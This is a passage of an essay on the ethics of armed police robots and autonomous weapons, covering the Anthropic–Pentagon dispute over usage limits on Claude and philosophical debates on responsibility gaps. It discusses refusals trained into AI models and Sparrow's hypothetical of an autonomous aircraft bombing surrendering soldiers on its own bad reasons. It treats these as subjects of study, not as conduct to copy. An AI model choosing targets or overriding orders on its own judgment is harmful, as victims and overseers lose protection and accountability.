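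The same problem can arise without robots, since a police sniper on a distant roof may also be quite safe. It matters much less in war, where soldiers may lawfully kill enemy fighters who pose no immediate threat to them. A commander who exposes soldiers to danger just to make the fight fairer does them a serious wrong, even though some people find it unfair to kill an enemy who has no chance to shoot back. It is also hard to see how exposing soldiers to danger would help the enemy's civilians.

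Critics also worry that machines make killing easier. Guariglia told 404 Media that officers who now have to confront a fellow human being could instead "deploy force by pressing a button", with much less emotional and physical effort. Eleni Manis, of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, told CBS News that officers deciding from a distance might not appreciate the gravity of what they were doing. Both predictions are plausible, but neither comes with data on how officers behave when they have such weapons. The weapons could also make officers less likely to kill, since an officer who is not afraid has more time to think.

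Even if officers think more carefully, wrongful deaths may rise. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a police force kills 10 people a year in armed standoffs, 2 of them unnecessarily. Robots give officers more time, which halves the share of unnecessary killings from 20% to 10%. But because robots also make killing so much easier for officers, the force now kills 30 people a year, 3 of them unnecessarily. The robots reduce unnecessary deaths only if total killings less than double. A study that measured only how well officers decided in each case would miss the increase.

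Cheap drones may also be leading to more attacks in war. The heavy toll of drone strikes on civilians in Sudan is consistent with this but does not prove it, because the same forces might have shelled the same towns if they had not had drones.

Machines that make killing cheaper and easier are a serious concern, but many earlier weapons also did this to some degree. Requiring senior approval and public reports might address much of the concern, at least where the government wants to restrain its own forces.

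### Orders that nobody refuses

A government that wants to restrain its forces has less need of soldiers who will disobey it. The third possible difference matters most when a government wants to do something terrible. A soldier ordered to fire into a crowd can refuse, aim high, warn the victims or testify afterwards. A machine fires if its controls and software allow it to. (What the law requires of soldiers who receive such orders belongs to the section on legal liability.)

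A remotely operated weapon still has a pilot, who can refuse, but a ruler with such weapons needs fewer people. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an army has 10,000 soldiers and 40% of them would refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A ruler who needs 8,000 soldiers to control the capital can't go ahead, because only 6,000 will obey. If armed drones reduce the number needed to 200, the ruler can easily find them among those 6,000, and the other soldiers' refusal no longer protects the protesters.

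People kill with machines that have no autonomy, so a ban on autonomous weapons would limit the danger but not remove it. If every drone needs its own pilot, a large attack needs many pilots, whereas one person could launch a thousand drones that select their own targets.

Repression also requires finding opponents, which has traditionally taken large numbers of informers and analysts. Software that reads messages and recognises faces can do some of their work. In a January 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons within democracies to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Both technologies reduce the number of people whose cooperation a government needs, and a government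 with both may need very few.

Written rules offer limited protection against this, because the people they restrain often have the power to waive them. The June manual in New Orleans barred officers from using drones to deploy "any specialized weapons" against people at protests, but it also let a captain approve departures from its procedures. Nothing suggests that anyone there planned to attack protesters. Still, a captain who wanted to use such weapons on a crowd would once have needed a line of officers to go along, and with armed drones might need only a pilot or two.

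Conscience is an unreliable safeguard against orders to kill. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead troops against the protesters in Beijing. The authorities imprisoned him, other commanders carried out the operation, and soldiers killed hundreds of people or more. In Rwanda in 1994, the organisers of the genocide found enormous numbers of people willing to kill their neighbours, many of them with machetes. But refusal probably prevents more killing than the record of open refusals suggests, because a ruler who expects the army to disobey may never give the order, and there is then little evidence that the expectation mattered.

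Designers may also be able to build refusal into machines, as Arkin's "ethical governor" and the Pentagon chatbot's reported answer about the boat strike suggest. The threat of a court martial, which can keep soldiers from refusing orders, would have no effect on software. But whoever controls the software can remove the refusal, perhaps from every machine on the same day. A ruler can wear down an army's conscience with propaganda and purges, but that takes longer and other people can see it happening.

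Defenders of armed machines can reply that soldiers also commit massacres out of anger, and that we must weigh these against the massacres that human conscience prevents. In 2005, US Marines killed 24 civilians in the Iraqi town of Haditha after a roadside bomb killed one of their comrades. A machine feels no grief or rage, so it would not do that on its own initiative.

This reply is right about autonomous weapons if the people who configure them are not acting out of anger. It hardly applies to remotely operated weapons, because an enraged pilot can steer a drone into a family as deliberately as an enraged Marine can shoot one. The pilot may be less frightened than the Marine. The drone's video may also help investigators, but only if commanders keep it and let them see it.

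Revenge killings by soldiers are easier to contain than massacres ordered by a ruler. Superiors can stop vengeful soldiers and courts can punish them, although they often fail to. When a ruler orders the killing, the people who would normally step in are the ones giving the orders. A vengeful squad can also kill only so many people before someone notices, while a government can keep going for months. Replacing soldiers with autonomous weapons could mean fewer revenge killings, but it also removes people who could refuse a ruler's orders. That trade might be worthwhile for an army under firm democratic control, which rarely needs this safeguard, but almost certainly not for a dictatorship. And a democracy that buys these weapons can't be sure what kind of government will control them in twenty years.

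### The robot makers' pledge

A ruler who replaced soldiers with machines would still depend on the people who make and maintain the machines, and those people might refuse to help, as soldiers might refuse to fight. In 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree signed an open letter promising not to arm their general-purpose robots.

A promise like this covers only the companies that make it and what they do themselves. It would not have prevented the killing in Dallas, where the police added the explosives. According to Mondaq, other companies now sell robots with flamethrowers and mount machine guns on robot dogs. Boston Dynamics seems to have recognised that a voluntary promise is not enough, since it testified in July 2025 in favour of the Massachusetts legislation, which would also bind its competitors and customers.

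Companies can also change their minds. Skydio, an American firm that supplies drones to many police departments, promised in 2020 not to put weapons on its drones. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said the company had got some things wrong. Asked about military customers, he said, "It's not our place to tell them what they can and can't do." Homeland Security News Wire's *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones* argues that whether American police arm their drones currently depends more on companies' ethical commitments than on laws. If so, Bry's remark is worrying even though it concerned the military, because it shows how easily a company can drop such a commitment.

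### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The most important test so far of a supplier's refusal involved Anthropic's AI model, Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, among other uses, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

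In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on Claude and permit it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to give up most of them but kept those on autonomous warfare and surveillance. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic said it believed that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

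Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February 2026 that the Pentagon had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The two sides were therefore arguing mainly about who should have the final say. The disagreement was still real because US policy does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so "all lawful uses" could include them if the Pentagon changed its mind.

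On 24 February the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats seem contradictory, since the first implies that Claude endangers national security and the second that it is essential to it. Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, and Hegseth announced that defence contractors could not do business with it. The Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

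Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. In April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, refused to suspend one of the designations while it considered the case (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026). The courts later reached opposite results. The table draws on the California order and two accounts of the appeals ruling, National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* and ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

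| | District court in California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026, by 2 votes to 1 |
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement statute, Section 3252 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can pose a risk under that law | An "adversary" who engages in sabotage or subversion | "Any person" who may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it |
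| How the court saw Anthropic's limits | Good-faith contract terms, which the law does not cover | Training Claude not to perform certain tasks counts as manipulating it |
| Motives | The government unlawfully retaliated against a critic | Anthropic may have "noble intentions", but its motive is irrelevant |
| Result | Designation unlawful | Designation stands |

The rulings conflict less than they appear to, because the courts applied laws that define a risk differently. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions. But the courts disagreed about the Pentagon's conduct. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for its "arrogance", while the D.C. Circuit rejected the company's claim of retaliation.

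They also emphasised different facts. Lin noted that the restrictions on military work existed only in the contract, and that Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The appeals majority emphasised that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model itself. Both can be true, since a company can train a model to avoid some tasks and forbid others only by contract. But if the government feared that a hidden limit might interfere with an operation, only the trained restrictions are good evidence for that fear. Even they are not very specific to Anthropic, because the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque.

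The appeals ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but does not bar other agencies from using Claude. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the judges had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026), and the court does not appear to have ruled on it by early December.

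The Pentagon has not softened its position. Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, complained on television on 20 November that Anthropic's terms prevented using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. The restriction he described is much broader than the two limits the California court described.

### Who should set the limits

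The simplest argument for letting a supplier set limits on the use of its product is that the supplier knows how the product fails. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons partly on these grounds, and the poor results of AI models on battlefield images suggest that the objection was reasonable. But the argument no longer applies once the product becomes reliable. It also doesn't settle who should decide, since a commander may sensibly use an imperfect tool when the alternatives are worse.

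A supplier can also appeal to conscience. We do not usually think that people must help with a killing they consider wrong just because it is legal, and a company consists of people. If armed machines replace thousands of soldiers who might have refused to carry out repression, engineers are among the few people left who can still refuse. Restricting the machines to "all lawful uses" offers little protection against this, because a repressive government will have its own lawyers decide what is lawful.

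The opposing argument is that voters can remove a president but not a chief executive. A company allowed to decide which lawful military operations its software will support has some power over war and peace that nobody gave it. Anthropic's two limits may be wise, but another company could refuse to support the defence of an ally because it wants to sell to the attacker. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that when the armed forces depend on an AI supplier that keeps control over lawful uses, they cannot be certain what the software will do for them in an operation.

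Those are good reasons for a government to choose another supplier, but much weaker reasons for punishing the one that refused. Thayer accepts that a company may decline the government's business, and Lin accepts in the ruling that the Pentagon may buy from whomever it likes. A refusal made openly, before a contract is signed, takes nothing from voters, because their government can still get what it wants elsewhere. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. A company that secretly built in a limit, or cut off its software during a battle, would be in a very different position.

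But the same fact makes an open refusal a weak safeguard against repression. If other suppliers will do the work, one company's refusal causes little more than delay and embarrassment. A limit that exists only in a contract would do even less, because a government planning to turn its weapons on its own citizens would be unlikely to honor it. A limit trained into the model might work better, since it would remain after the company had lost control of how the model was used. But the D.C. Circuit treated that kind of limit as manipulation. On its reasoning, a company that trained a model never to help fire on peaceful protesters might also be a supply-chain risk if the Pentagon considered the operation lawful.

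Ideally, legislatures would set such limits, because they have democratic authority that companies lack and their laws would apply to every supplier. Such laws would answer most of the objections to Anthropic's position, though they would not help if a government stopped obeying the law. Until then, it seems reasonable to let companies refuse openly and governments buy elsewhere.

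## Whether anyone is responsible when an autonomous weapon kills wrongly

After police in Dallas killed Micah Johnson with a robot, their chief said he had made the decision, so anyone who thought the killing was wrong knew whom to blame. It is harder to say who is to blame for the three deaths in Zaporizhzhia, because nobody picked those people as targets and it would be absurd to blame the drone. Some philosophers think autonomous weapons create a responsibility gap, in which nobody can fairly be blamed. Robillard (2025), in *Does Terminator Have Rights?*, calls the argument from this gap one of the most popular objections in principle to these weapons, although he rejects it.

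### Matthias on machines that learn

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, gave the problem its name. His main examples were lifts, toys and space vehicles rather than weapons, but the argument is general:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it.
2. They have enough control only if they can predict how it will behave.
3. Nobody can predict how a machine will behave if it goes on learning while people use it.
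4. So nobody is responsible for what such a machine does.

Matthias thinks the operating instructions for an ordinary machine divide responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. They tell the operator what the machine will do, which puts the operator in control of it. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Sometimes nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We treat the loss as an accident and share the cost.

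Suppose that the vehicle steers itself. It photographs the ground it crosses, records how difficult each stretch was and uses these records to choose its route. If it drives into a hole, the technician can point out that nobody commanded it to go there. The programmer can say that the method was sound and that the vehicle acted on pictures it had collected on Mars. Lifts in some office towers similarly learn by trial and error where passengers will be waiting. Because this way of learning requires errors, the manufacturer cannot remove them all, and one day a lift may strand an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour.

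The weak point is the second premise. A drunk driver cannot predict whether he will hit anyone, but he is responsible if he does, because he knew he was taking a serious risk. Matthias dismisses statistical prediction in a footnote, on the grounds that even knowing that 97% of lifts run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but a person can be responsible without having had a guarantee. A manufacturer that knows roughly how often its lifts will strand people has chosen to take that risk, and we can ask whether the choice was reasonable. His argument therefore works best for machines whose error rate nobody can estimate.

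### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

Sparrow applied the worry to war in 2007 with an imaginary case. An aircraft controlled by a sophisticated AI bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The AI has not mistaken them for anyone else, and its orders were not confused. It has reasons, but bad ones. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much, or it was seeking revenge for robots that the enemy had destroyed. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. His argument that nobody could fairly face one here, and that such weapons are therefore wrong, goes roughly as follows:

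1. An army fights justly only if someone can be fairly responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for what a truly autonomous weapon chooses to do.
3. The commander who sent it is not responsible either.
4. The weapon cannot be responsible.
5. There is nobody else who could be.
6. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

He gives two grounds for excusing the programmers. They may have warned the buyer that the weapon could attack the wrong targets, in which case whoever uses it anyway is responsible. And if the weapon learns from experience, it may make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

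The warning only moves responsibility from the programmers to the commander, so it does not create a gap. The comparison with parents is also doubtful, because parents do not raise children to send them out with bombs and cannot keep an unreliable adult switched off. Engineers who don't know whether their weapon will attack prisoners can refuse to hand it over. If they hand it over without a warning, they seem clearly responsible. The second premise is true only of engineers who gave an honest warning, or who tested the weapon properly and had no reason to expect the problem.

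The commander is a harder case. When a shell lands off target, we hold the officer who ordered the shot responsible, because that officer accepted the risk. Sparrow agrees that this may be good enough for weapons that are merely unpredictable, as he thinks existing ones are. But he finds it strange to treat a weapon that chooses its own targets the same way. If autonomy only made weapons harder to predict, more autonomous weapons would be less reliable, yet armies want them because they expect them to be more reliable. He concludes that the machine's orders do not determine what it does, and that once it is autonomous enough, it is unfair to blame the officer for its choices.

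This conclusion depends on a principle he states earlier, that nobody else is responsible for what an agent does autonomously. The principle is false even for human beings. Someone who hires a killer is responsible for the murder, although the killer could have refused. If an officer puts a soldier who has already murdered prisoners in charge of new ones, and the soldier murders again, the officer shares the responsibility even if he did not want the crime.

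It also matters less than Sparrow suggests that the weapon *could* do something else. A commander may be surer that an experienced sergeant will take a hill than that a shell will hit it, even though only the sergeant can disobey. To judge whether the commander took an unreasonable risk, we need to know how likely the bad outcome was and what the commander knew about it. It would be unfair to blame a commander who had good evidence that the weapon would spare people who surrender. It would not be unfair to blame one who had never asked. (Whether a court could convict either of them depends partly on criminal intent, which the next section covers.)

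The case for excusing the machine is much stronger. Sparrow argues that being responsible means being a fitting object of punishment, and that punishment must make the offender suffer. We could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but a grieving relative would not be satisfied to hear that it was "suffering" because nobody had oiled its gears. It would have to suffer in a way that would oblige us to compensate it if it turned out to be innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. People may dispute whether responsibility requires the ability to suffer, but on any plausible view a classifier with a list of targets is not responsible for anything.

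### Whether someone must answer for every death

Sparrow gives several reasons for his first premise. If nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them like vermin. Their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. The rule against attacking civilians has to apply to somebody, and nobody will fear prosecution for war crimes if courts cannot identify the criminals. Sparrow accepts that nobody is responsible for some accidents, but he objects to weapons that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

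These are good reasons for wanting someone to answer for each death, but a person can answer for a death without being to blame for it. If a patient dies of a rare complication after a properly performed operation, the hospital owes the family an honest explanation and perhaps compensation. It doesn't have to find a culprit, and the lack of one doesn't mean it treated the patient like vermin. A commander could likewise explain to a family why the army sent the weapon, what the army knew about the risks and what it did to reduce them.

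Sparrow's argument seems to need both meanings of "responsible". The first premise is most plausible if it requires only a person who can explain and make amends, but the reasons for excusing the programmers and the commander show at most that they do not deserve punishment. Sparrow could reply that he means blame throughout, but he would then have to explain why blameless deaths are acceptable as accidents but unacceptable when a weapon causes them regularly, even if it causes fewer wrongful deaths than soldiers do. His best answer is probably that people who know they cannot be punished may take less care. But this is a reason to make somebody liable, which a state can do without giving up the weapon.

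### The child soldier and the person who arms him

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. Children can make decisions that their commanders do not control, but they are too immature to bear full blame. In his view, nobody is responsible when an army of children kills civilians.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, draw the opposite conclusion from the comparison. The Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and forced them to fight. Simpson and Müller think its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants are obviously responsible for the killings those children committed. It is negligent to give someone a dangerous tool they are not competent to use, even for a permissible task. An instructor who gives a learner the car keys and stays at home is responsible for the crash, however close the learner was to passing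 the test.

Simpson and Müller accept that this kind of gap can exist elsewhere. In England in 1993, two ten-year-old boys abducted and killed a toddler, James Bulger. They think nobody was fully morally responsible if the boys' parents could not have foreseen the killing, although a court did hold the boys legally responsible and convicted them of murder. Autonomous weapons are different because somebody always arms them and sends them out, which nobody did with the boys.

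This reply justifies blaming anyone who launches a weapon carelessly, but it does not settle whether careful people are to blame. Kony is guilty partly because nobody should arm children. An army that has tested a weapon thoroughly, and has good evidence that it makes fewer mistakes than soldiers, is not obviously negligent in using it. If the weapon then kills a civilian, the comparison with Kony does not identify anyone to blame.

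### How a reliability standard settles who is at fault

Simpson and Müller accept this result and argue that it is not unusual. Their first example is a bridge, which an engineer must build to a required standard of reliability, an inspector must check, and drivers must use within its weight limit. If a 7-ton truck crosses a bridge with a 5-ton limit and the bridge collapses, the driver is at fault. If the concrete had too much sand in it, the engineer is at fault, and probably the inspector too. But suppose the bridge collapses after rain so heavy that it comes once in 300 years. Nobody is to blame if the extra money needed to build a bridge that could survive such rain would have done more good elsewhere.

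Investigators can usually work out why a particular bridge fell, but they may learn nothing from a single bad reaction to a drug. Simpson and Müller suppose that an anti-malarial drug is acceptable if no more than 1 in 1,000 patients hallucinates. If 50,000 people take it, the standard allows 50 cases. A patient called Andy who hallucinates cannot tell from his own case whether the manufacturer did anything wrong. If 45 others hallucinate, it probably did not, but if 400 do, something is wrong with the drug or with how doctors are prescribing it. Even in the first case, the company may owe Andy compensation because it sold a product that it knew could harm people, which would make it responsible but not blameworthy.

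They suggest treating autonomous weapons in the same way, and mention a standard of one non-combatant killed for every 100 combatants attacked. Suppose an army uses such a weapon against 2,000 combatants. The standard allows it to kill 20 non-combatants. If the army follows the instructions and the weapon kills 18, nobody is to blame for those deaths. If it kills 60, somebody is probably at fault. It may be the engineers who built the weapon, the officials who approved it or, if the army did not follow the instructions, the commanders.

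A particular family can learn little from this account. If a manufacturing defect tripled the error rate, about 40 of the 60 people would otherwise have lived, but there may be no way to tell which 40. Each family would know only that there was a two in three chance that the defect had killed their relative. The engineers in this example are clearly to blame for the defect, but not for any identifiable death. Someone who wants an answer for each death, as Sparrow does, may find that unsatisfying.

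It can also take many attacks to show that a weapon fails the standard. After attacks on 100 combatants, the standard allows one wrongful death, but a weapon that exactly meets it would cause three or more about 8% of the time by chance. Three deaths at that stage are therefore only weak evidence of a fault. The ratio also depends on where the army uses the weapon, as the earlier example of the classifier's threshold showed. A sensible standard would have to specify the setting, so that a commander who moved the weapon from an empty valley to a town would be to blame for what followed.

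Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, object that this account comes close to assuming what it needs to prove. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but people still disagree about what it means for AI, where many companies may have influenced the system and its behaviour may be hard to foresee. The criticism is fair but applies much more to some weapons than others. Testers can measure how often a fixed classifier confuses buses with trucks, even if no one can explain the errors.

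The account is also stricter than it first appears. Simpson and Müller hold that governments must set the standard and license a weapon only after thorough testing and inspection, and that governments share the blame if they fail to regulate. An army that launches an untested weapon therefore cannot excuse a death as a permitted malfunction. Nor can the people who sent drones to attack propane tanks at a petrol station, because the fault lay in their choice of target.

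### Who bears the risk

A reliability standard could be fair to engineers and still unfair to the people the weapon endangers. An army that sends machines instead of soldiers removes the risk to its own side, but civilians on the other side, who never agreed to this, may still die. Simpson and Müller compare these civilians to pedestrians in a world where only one group owns cars. They ask when it is fair to redistribute risk, using examples that start from the philosopher James Lenman's work. In these examples, 20 million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and there are four ways to reduce the total risk.

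| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Halve everyone's risk | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Endanger a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, and 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Protect half completely | No risk for 10 million people, and 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |
| Quarter everyone's risk | 1 in 2 million for everyone | 10 |

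Endangering a minority causes fewer deaths than halving everyone's risk, but it is hard to justify to the million people whose risk it multiplies by five for the sake of the others. Protecting half completely is also unequal, but it leaves nobody worse off than before. Quartering everyone's risk would be fairer still if it were possible.

Simpson and Müller think that autonomous weapons can work like the policy that completely protects half the people, with the army's own soldiers as the protected half. They call civilians' risk of unjust death *r*1 when the force is all human and *r*2 when it includes autonomous weapons. Using the weapons is fair only if *r*2 is as low as technology allows and lower than *r*1, so that even the civilians who face the machines are safer than they would be with an all-human force.

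This is a good test, but armies would have to apply it to groups of civilians as well as to the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million civilians each face a 1 in 10,000 risk from soldiers, so 100 are likely to die. An autonomous weapon that hunts pick-up trucks carrying machine guns reduces the risk to 1 in 50,000 for most of them. But it sometimes mistakes a ladder for a gun, so 50,000 people who drive pick-ups for work now face a risk of 1 in 2,000. Expected deaths fall from 100 to 44, so *r*2 is well below *r*1 on average. Yet the drivers are five times as likely to die as before, which is what made it unfair to endanger a minority. This sort of result is quite likely because a classifier's mistakes follow a pattern.

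The test also has to count soldiers who have surrendered, like those in the bombed column. Simpson and Müller mostly speak of combatants and non-combatants for simplicity, but a weapon could spare every civilian and still kill prisoners. They also acknowledge that governments may go to war more readily if they can send machines, which could leave civilians less safe overall. Without published error rates from combat, outsiders cannot yet say whether any autonomous weapon passes the test.

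### Accepting responsibility in advance

Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for what happens in war, and grant that neither the programmers nor the machine can be. But they think he overlooked that a person of high rank, such as a president or a general, could sign a "blank check", publicly accepting responsibility beforehand for whatever the weapons do. This would be a condition of holding the office. A ship's captain already accepts something similar, since we may blame the captain for what the officers do without tracing it to any particular order. If nobody is willing to sign, they argue, the army should not use the weapons.

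A 2022 proposal by Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard, which Chomanski (2023) discusses in *A Moral Bind?*, also requires a human to accept responsibility before an army may use an autonomous weapon. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* addresses the more general question of whether certain people can take responsibility for harm that AI causes simply by saying so.

The answer depends on what kind of responsibility we want. A person can promise to explain a death, compensate the family or resign, and so acquire a duty to do it, but a promise can't make an innocent person guilty. A man who volunteers to serve his brother's prison sentence consents to the punishment but still doesn't deserve it. Champagne and Tonkens admit that their proposal resembles scapegoating, but think that consent makes it fair. Consent does leave a general who volunteers with little ground for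 complaint, but it doesn't give the victims' families what they presumably want, which is punishment for someone who did wrong.

Still, the signature could be useful. A general who will have to answer for every mistake has a strong reason to ask for the test results before signing, and cannot later claim ignorance of the risk that the weapon might go wrong. This depends on the army enforcing the bargain. Champagne and Tonkens consider the cynical objection that a new official would simply sign after each disaster, and reply that people learn from what happened to their predecessors. But officials will not learn much caution if their predecessors were allowed to retire quietly.

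In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke (2013) argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility among people at different levels and limits what subordinates may do. If an autonomous weapon operates inside that hierarchy, its creators and its military and civilian superiors can all be responsible for its actions, without one person volunteering to take the blame.

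In cases like Zaporizhzhia, sharing responsibility among many people does not make each person's responsibility negligible. If two people push a car off a cliff with someone inside, each is fully responsible for the death. In the same way, the person who listed propane tanks as targets and the person who launched the drones can both be fully responsible for an attack on a petrol station.

Small faults that add up are a more serious problem for Schulzke's view. Suppose one engineer mislabels a few training images, a tester skips trials in snow because a deadline is close, and a commander launches the weapon on a snowy day without reading the last page of the test report. The weapon destroys a school bus. Each person did something slightly wrong, but nothing nearly as bad as killing a bus full of children. The chain of command shows us where to look for the faults, but it doesn't make any of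 them grave. It also lets the people at the top push the blame downwards. Longo (2026), in *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, warns that without clearly assigned roles, blame tends to fall on the operator nearest the system, which a later section discusses.

### Four kinds of gap

Philosophers call the difficulty in the school bus example the "problem of many hands". It is older than AI, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that companies and bureaucracies can produce it without learning machines. They also think people who discuss "the" responsibility gap are treating at least four different gaps as one. The examples in the table apply their definitions to weapons.

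| Gap | What is missing | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Several people each make a small or excusable mistake, and together they cause a wrongful death |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their reasons to one another | An operator cannot say why the software picked this truck rather than that one |
| Public accountability | Officials who explain and justify their conduct to the public | An army says that the software belongs to a private company, which keeps its workings secret |
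| Active responsibility | People who know their duty to prevent harm and are able and willing to carry it out | Soldiers know the law but lack the training to use a new weapon lawfully, or cannot resist pressure from their superiors |

Distinguishing the four gaps helps because a remedy for one may do nothing about the others. A general who accepts responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does can be punished, but may still have no idea why it attacked a bus. Better tools for explaining the software would help the operator, but would not make a secretive government publish anything. Only active responsibility concerns what people do before the harm. It is arguably the most important of the four, since preventing a wrongful killing does more for the victims than blaming someone afterwards.

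Several of these gaps can also arise when a human approves every shot. Sparrow noticed this in 2007, when researchers were working on cockpit displays that would use AI to label other aircraft as friend or foe. A pilot who fires because of a wrong label has made the decision, but the mistake did not begin with the pilot. The targeting support systems that armies use today raise the same problem on the ground.

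Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call Matthias and Sparrow "fatalists", who treat the gap as new and impossible to close, and Simpson and Müller "deflationists", who treat it as neither new nor a problem. The second label is a bit unfair, as Simpson and Müller would let an army use the weapons only under strict conditions. But they deal almost entirely with culpability, so a weapon could meet their standard even if nobody involved could explain any of its mistakes.

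### Recent doubts about the gap

Much of the recent work denies that there is a responsibility gap or attributes the problem to something other than the technology. Wood (2024) argues that in almost all cases some person is obviously responsible for deciding to deploy the weapon and for what follows. *AI and Responsibility* (2025) argues that AI leads to an abundance of responsible people rather than a shortage. *Uncovering the gap* argues that the supposed gap is either the problem of many hands or a question about whether groups can be responsible as groups. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, trace the problem to how we think about responsibility, not to any advanced technology.

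The claim of abundance is persuasive for weapons, at least as a claim about who had a part in the decision. A state has to develop or buy the weapon, and officers have to choose where to send it, so there are usually plenty of people to question. But many people can each be a little responsible without anyone being very blameworthy, as in the school bus example.

Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that using an unpredictable weapon can be the very thing people did wrong, whereas Matthias argues that unpredictability excuses them. The law of war requires commanders to foresee the effects of using a weapon as far as is reasonable, though it does not require the weapon to have intentions. If commanders cannot reliably understand how a system will behave in a given setting, they may not use it there, and those who authorise it anyway are culpable. Filler's view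 is much more convincing when the people involved knew, or should have known, how unpredictable the weapon was. It does not cover a commander who was misled by falsified test results, but then the person who falsified them is to blame.

Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, give an account of responsibility that does not depend on fault. They write about AI agents in general, and their running example is a program that handles a researcher's letters and appointments. It acts too often for her to check each step, so she sets rules in advance, including when it must ask her, then inspects the results and revises the rules. Because she had the chance to take precautions, she must answer for what it does even if she was not at fault. A commander who sets an autonomous weapon's area, classes of target and threshold before sending it out is in a similar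 position. This account fits the hospital's duty to the family well, but a commander who owes only an answer might give a good one and face no penalty.

A mathematical result bears on the same choice. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, set out four conditions for assigning responsibility to individuals:

- Nobody is responsible without having helped to cause the outcome.
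- Nobody is more responsible than their ability to predict the outcome allows.
- At least one individual bears more than a trivial share for every type of outcome.
- The shares account for all of the responsibility.

They proved that, within their model, no scheme for dividing responsibility can meet all four conditions once machines are autonomous enough and people and machines influence each other in a loop. Such schemes do exist below that level of autonomy. Roughly, if people could foresee only part of what happened, and nobody may be held responsible for more than they could foresee, their shares of responsibility will not add up to the whole.

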